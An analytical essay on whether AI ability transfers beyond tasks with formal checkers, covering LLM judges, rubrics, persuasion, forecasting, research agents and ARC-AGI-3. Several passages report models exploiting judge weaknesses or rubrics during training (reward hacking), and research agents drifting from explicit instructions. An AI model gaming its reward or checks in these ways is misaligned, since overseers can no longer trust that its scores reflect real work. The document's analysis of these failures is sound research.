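Where no such program exists, developers usually reward a model according to people's ratings of its answers, which are only as good as the raters' judgement. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) fact-checked thousands of conversations from a set of persuasion experiments. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they learned as much from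 false claims as from true ones. Training a model on these listeners' ratings would therefore do little to favour true claims over false ones.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller pieces. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and take away four for recommending a dangerous drug. A language model acting as judge then marks each answer against the rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) found that training this way worked better on medical questions than asking the judge for one overall score. However, a good treatment the doctor never thought of earns no points, and the model being trained can collect points by mentioning everything rubrics usually reward.

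A language model can also judge answers without a rubric, replacing human raters at lower cost. But the judge may share the blind spots of the model it is judging, and the model tends to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses during training. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges sometimes accepted answers consisting only of a colon or the words "Thought process:".

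These mistakes matter more when good answers are rare. Suppose a judge accepts every good answer and 1% of bad ones. If one answer in ten is good, about 92% of the answers it accepts are good. If only one in 10,000 is good, as might be true of a real discovery, only about 1% of the accepted answers are good, and training mostly reinforces whatever led the judge to accept bad answers. Lean almost never accepts a false proof, so it can identify correct proofs even when they are very rare.

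Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of an imperfect judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated one large network as the true judge, trained smaller networks to copy its preferences, and then had a small network pick the best of many answers. The true score of the chosen answers followed the formula

d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection had moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants found by experiment. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β and then falls, although the small network's own score keeps rising. An imperfect judge can therefore improve a model for a while, but it becomes unreliable as the answers get more unusual.

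### Transfer from mathematics and code

Developers could avoid this problem if practice on checkable tasks also made a model better at everything else. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models and found that most of the ones that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. They then trained one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other subjects too, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them.

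Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of task in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, even when trained on other kinds of task. Their performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when they trained on those tasks directly. This suggests that training on mathematics brings out abilities a model has already partly learned from human text, and does less for skills that are rare in that text.

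Both studies used models much smaller than frontier models, and they had to measure transfer with tests that have known answers. We need results from real people and events to find out whether models are superhuman at tasks without known answers.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

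The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their opponents were ordinary commercial models, such as Claude and Gemini, with instructions to persuade by providing information. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in percentage points:

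| Persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 7 pence.

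The AI's advantage over the debaters came from speed and length. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The models are superhuman at changing minds in a text conversation, probably because they supply more claims in the time available. The experiments don't show that the models understand people better or think of better arguments than a champion debater.

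Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither group's effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive than a debater.

Even so, this is good evidence that models can beat experts at a task with no formal checker. However, the task has a measurable result, which a developer could train a model to maximise.

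### Forecasting

Forecasts also can't be checked when they are made, but they can be scored once the outcome is known. A common penalty is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. The expected penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability, whatever other people think.

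In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems but projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The professionals also won its spring tournament. By July, several AI systems were probably as good as superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

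Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Each season has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part in who wins. A forecaster who works with Preseen, a company that builds such systems, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that these tournaments are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests. He thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. For example, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for one question.

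The best forecasting systems are usually a language model with extensive software around it. Hindustan Times describes how developers give a system only the information available on some past date, have it forecast events whose outcomes they already know, adjust its instructions and try again. People can't practise this way because they can't forget what happened. The method turns history into a large set of problems with known answers, which makes forecasting more like mathematics than it first appears.

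Planning requires conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city halved its police budget. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that the systems were probably still worse than the best people. Past events provide much less practice for conditional forecasts, because nobody observes what would have happened if the city had chosen differently. Sutton and LeCun similarly complain that language models are weak at predicting the consequences of actions.

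### AI research with and without a metric

AI research is a useful test of how much a checker matters because some of its tasks have one and others don't. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed score, such as training a small language model as efficiently as possible. They wanted to know how well agents do when nobody has specified what counts as success.

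An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One question concerned the personalities that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model's data have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers gave the agent no hints and then reviewed what it had written.

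Both authors rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised its drafts, it added caveats instead of redesigning the study. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent.

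Kirgis and colleagues are rightly cautious about using a model judge as a reward for research, even though the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. Both papers were bad, so a judge that rejected everything would have done equally well, and a model can't learn from a reward that is always zero. One of the external AI reviewers had also recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

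Two failures are very little evidence about how often agents fail, since an agent with a 70% chance of success on each paper would still fail on both 9% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores, because the same kinds recurred when the researchers repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. But both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the study describes what agents could do in mid-2026.

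AI companies give more optimistic accounts of their own research. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about Sol doesn't mention this work. The claim may still be true, because tuning a small model involves many measurable targets, and agents already do well at that kind of research.

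### Zenil's compression test

Another way to test for general ability is to ask a system to find rules in unfamiliar data. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues proposed such a test in *Nature Communications* in 2026. As Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, in *SuperARC*, explain, they regard understanding as a form of compression: a short program that reproduces a long sequence must have captured its pattern. They gave language models 100 short binary sequences and asked for a formula that would generate each one. The score is

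φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100

where ρ₁ is the share of answers that are correct and do more than copy the sequence, ρ₂ the share that correctly list the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share that simply print the sequence. Each δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how well those answers compress the data.

GPT-4.5, which only listed positions, had the highest score of any language model, 0.042. Several older or smaller models printed every sequence and scored about 0.007. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every answer wrong and scored zero. The researchers, whose own hybrid method scored 1, conclude that further progress requires symbolic methods.

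The zeros are a doubtful measure of ability, because models that write working software can also copy out a short string of digits, which would have earned them more than zero. They may have attempted real formulas and made mistakes, or the very brief prompt may have misled them, and we can't tell which from the scores. The scoring also penalises the right answer to some questions. Printing the string is often the best anyone can do, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one in 500 binary strings can be shortened by ten bits or more. The hybrid gets a perfect score "by design", since the scoring uses the same method to measure complexity.

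*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports contrary evidence. A language model trained only on text compressed small images to 48% of their original size, better than PNG, and also beat a standard audio format. These results leave out the size of the model itself, which is enormous, but they show that a model can learn regularities from text that help it predict other kinds of data.

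Zenil's own view is milder than the paper's conclusion. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he says people who expected pattern matching and more data to be enough were "more right than I believed at the beginning". He adds that the systems behind recent mathematical results are no longer just language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools.

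### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two sets of scores for Astra, which differ in the harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
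|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with this second harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

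The harness contains no planner and no rules about the games, so the points it added for Astra came from letting the model retain its earlier reasoning, as human players do. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness. Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points, and changing the harness added another 37. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and credited the whole difference to the model.

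Better memory helps other models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same two features on Sol. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This figure is self-reported, and the harness may do more than preserve memory. If the figure holds up, standard scores greatly understate what several current models can do with suitable software.

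Advocates of hybrid systems can point to how Astra played. It wrote its notes in a compact shorthand of its own, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one of the mechanisms. In a separate test where it could run programs, it wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols. These programs are clearly symbolic components, but Astra devised them itself after seeing the game, whereas people designed the planner in the Tufts robot and the rules in AlphaGeometry. Astra also did nearly as well without running any code, so it didn't need the programs for these games.

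With OpenAI's context management and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even once it could finish the games. Astra was compared with about 500 members of the public, so the result doesn't show that it learns faster than the best players. ARC Prize also says the result does not make Astra a general intelligence, because the games are small, have fixed rules and always have a definite goal. The games therefore don't test much of what went wrong for the research agents, which had to decide for themselves when a question was settled.

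### Learning after deployment

Astra's result weakens one part of Sutton's case for continual learning, since a model with frozen parameters evidently can learn the rules of a new game by playing it. But what the model learns lasts only as long as its notes and working text. A person who had played a hundred such games would approach the next one differently. The published scores don't show whether Astra would, because the harness keeps notes during a game but doesn't carry them over to the next one.

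Longer projects give some reason to doubt that superhuman results extend beyond checkable tasks. Over six days, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper should be. The forecasting systems did improve over months, but partly because their developers studied old forecasts and changed the software.

Saved notes might be enough to replace changes to the parameters. A simple test would be to give one agent several hundred related tasks in a row, let it save any notes and programs, and compare it on the last fifty with an identical agent that started fresh. If the experienced agent did much better, and kept improving as the series grew longer, frozen parameters would be less of an obstacle than Sutton and Byrnes think. If it soon stopped improving while human experts continued to improve, their objection would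 be much stronger.

### Evidence that would show transfer

A convincing test of transfer would use results that no developer could have trained on. For example, researchers in several sciences could ask a model and the leading specialists to propose experiments, then run the proposals without knowing who made them. If a model that had practised mainly on mathematics and code consistently chose better experiments than the best specialists, that would be strong evidence that its ability extends to fields without a checker. The evidence would be much weaker if the model beat them in only one field, after special training.

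The method Kirgis and colleagues used could supply evidence against transfer. Suppose models keep getting better at open mathematical problems, but agents based on them attempt 20 unpublished research questions and fail every time. That would rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 14%. Mixing a few unlabelled papers by people in with the agents' papers would show whether the reviewers were rejecting everything. If the agents kept failing through several generations of models while the mathematical results improved, it would be hard to maintain that models gain research judgement as they gain mathematical ability.

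Developers would also have to disclose what they trained their models on. If a developer paid thousands of scientists to write rubrics, its model might become an excellent researcher, and outsiders might not be able to distinguish this from transfer from checkable tasks. Either route could produce a very capable system, but rubrics have to be written again for each field and can only reward work that their authors recognise as good.
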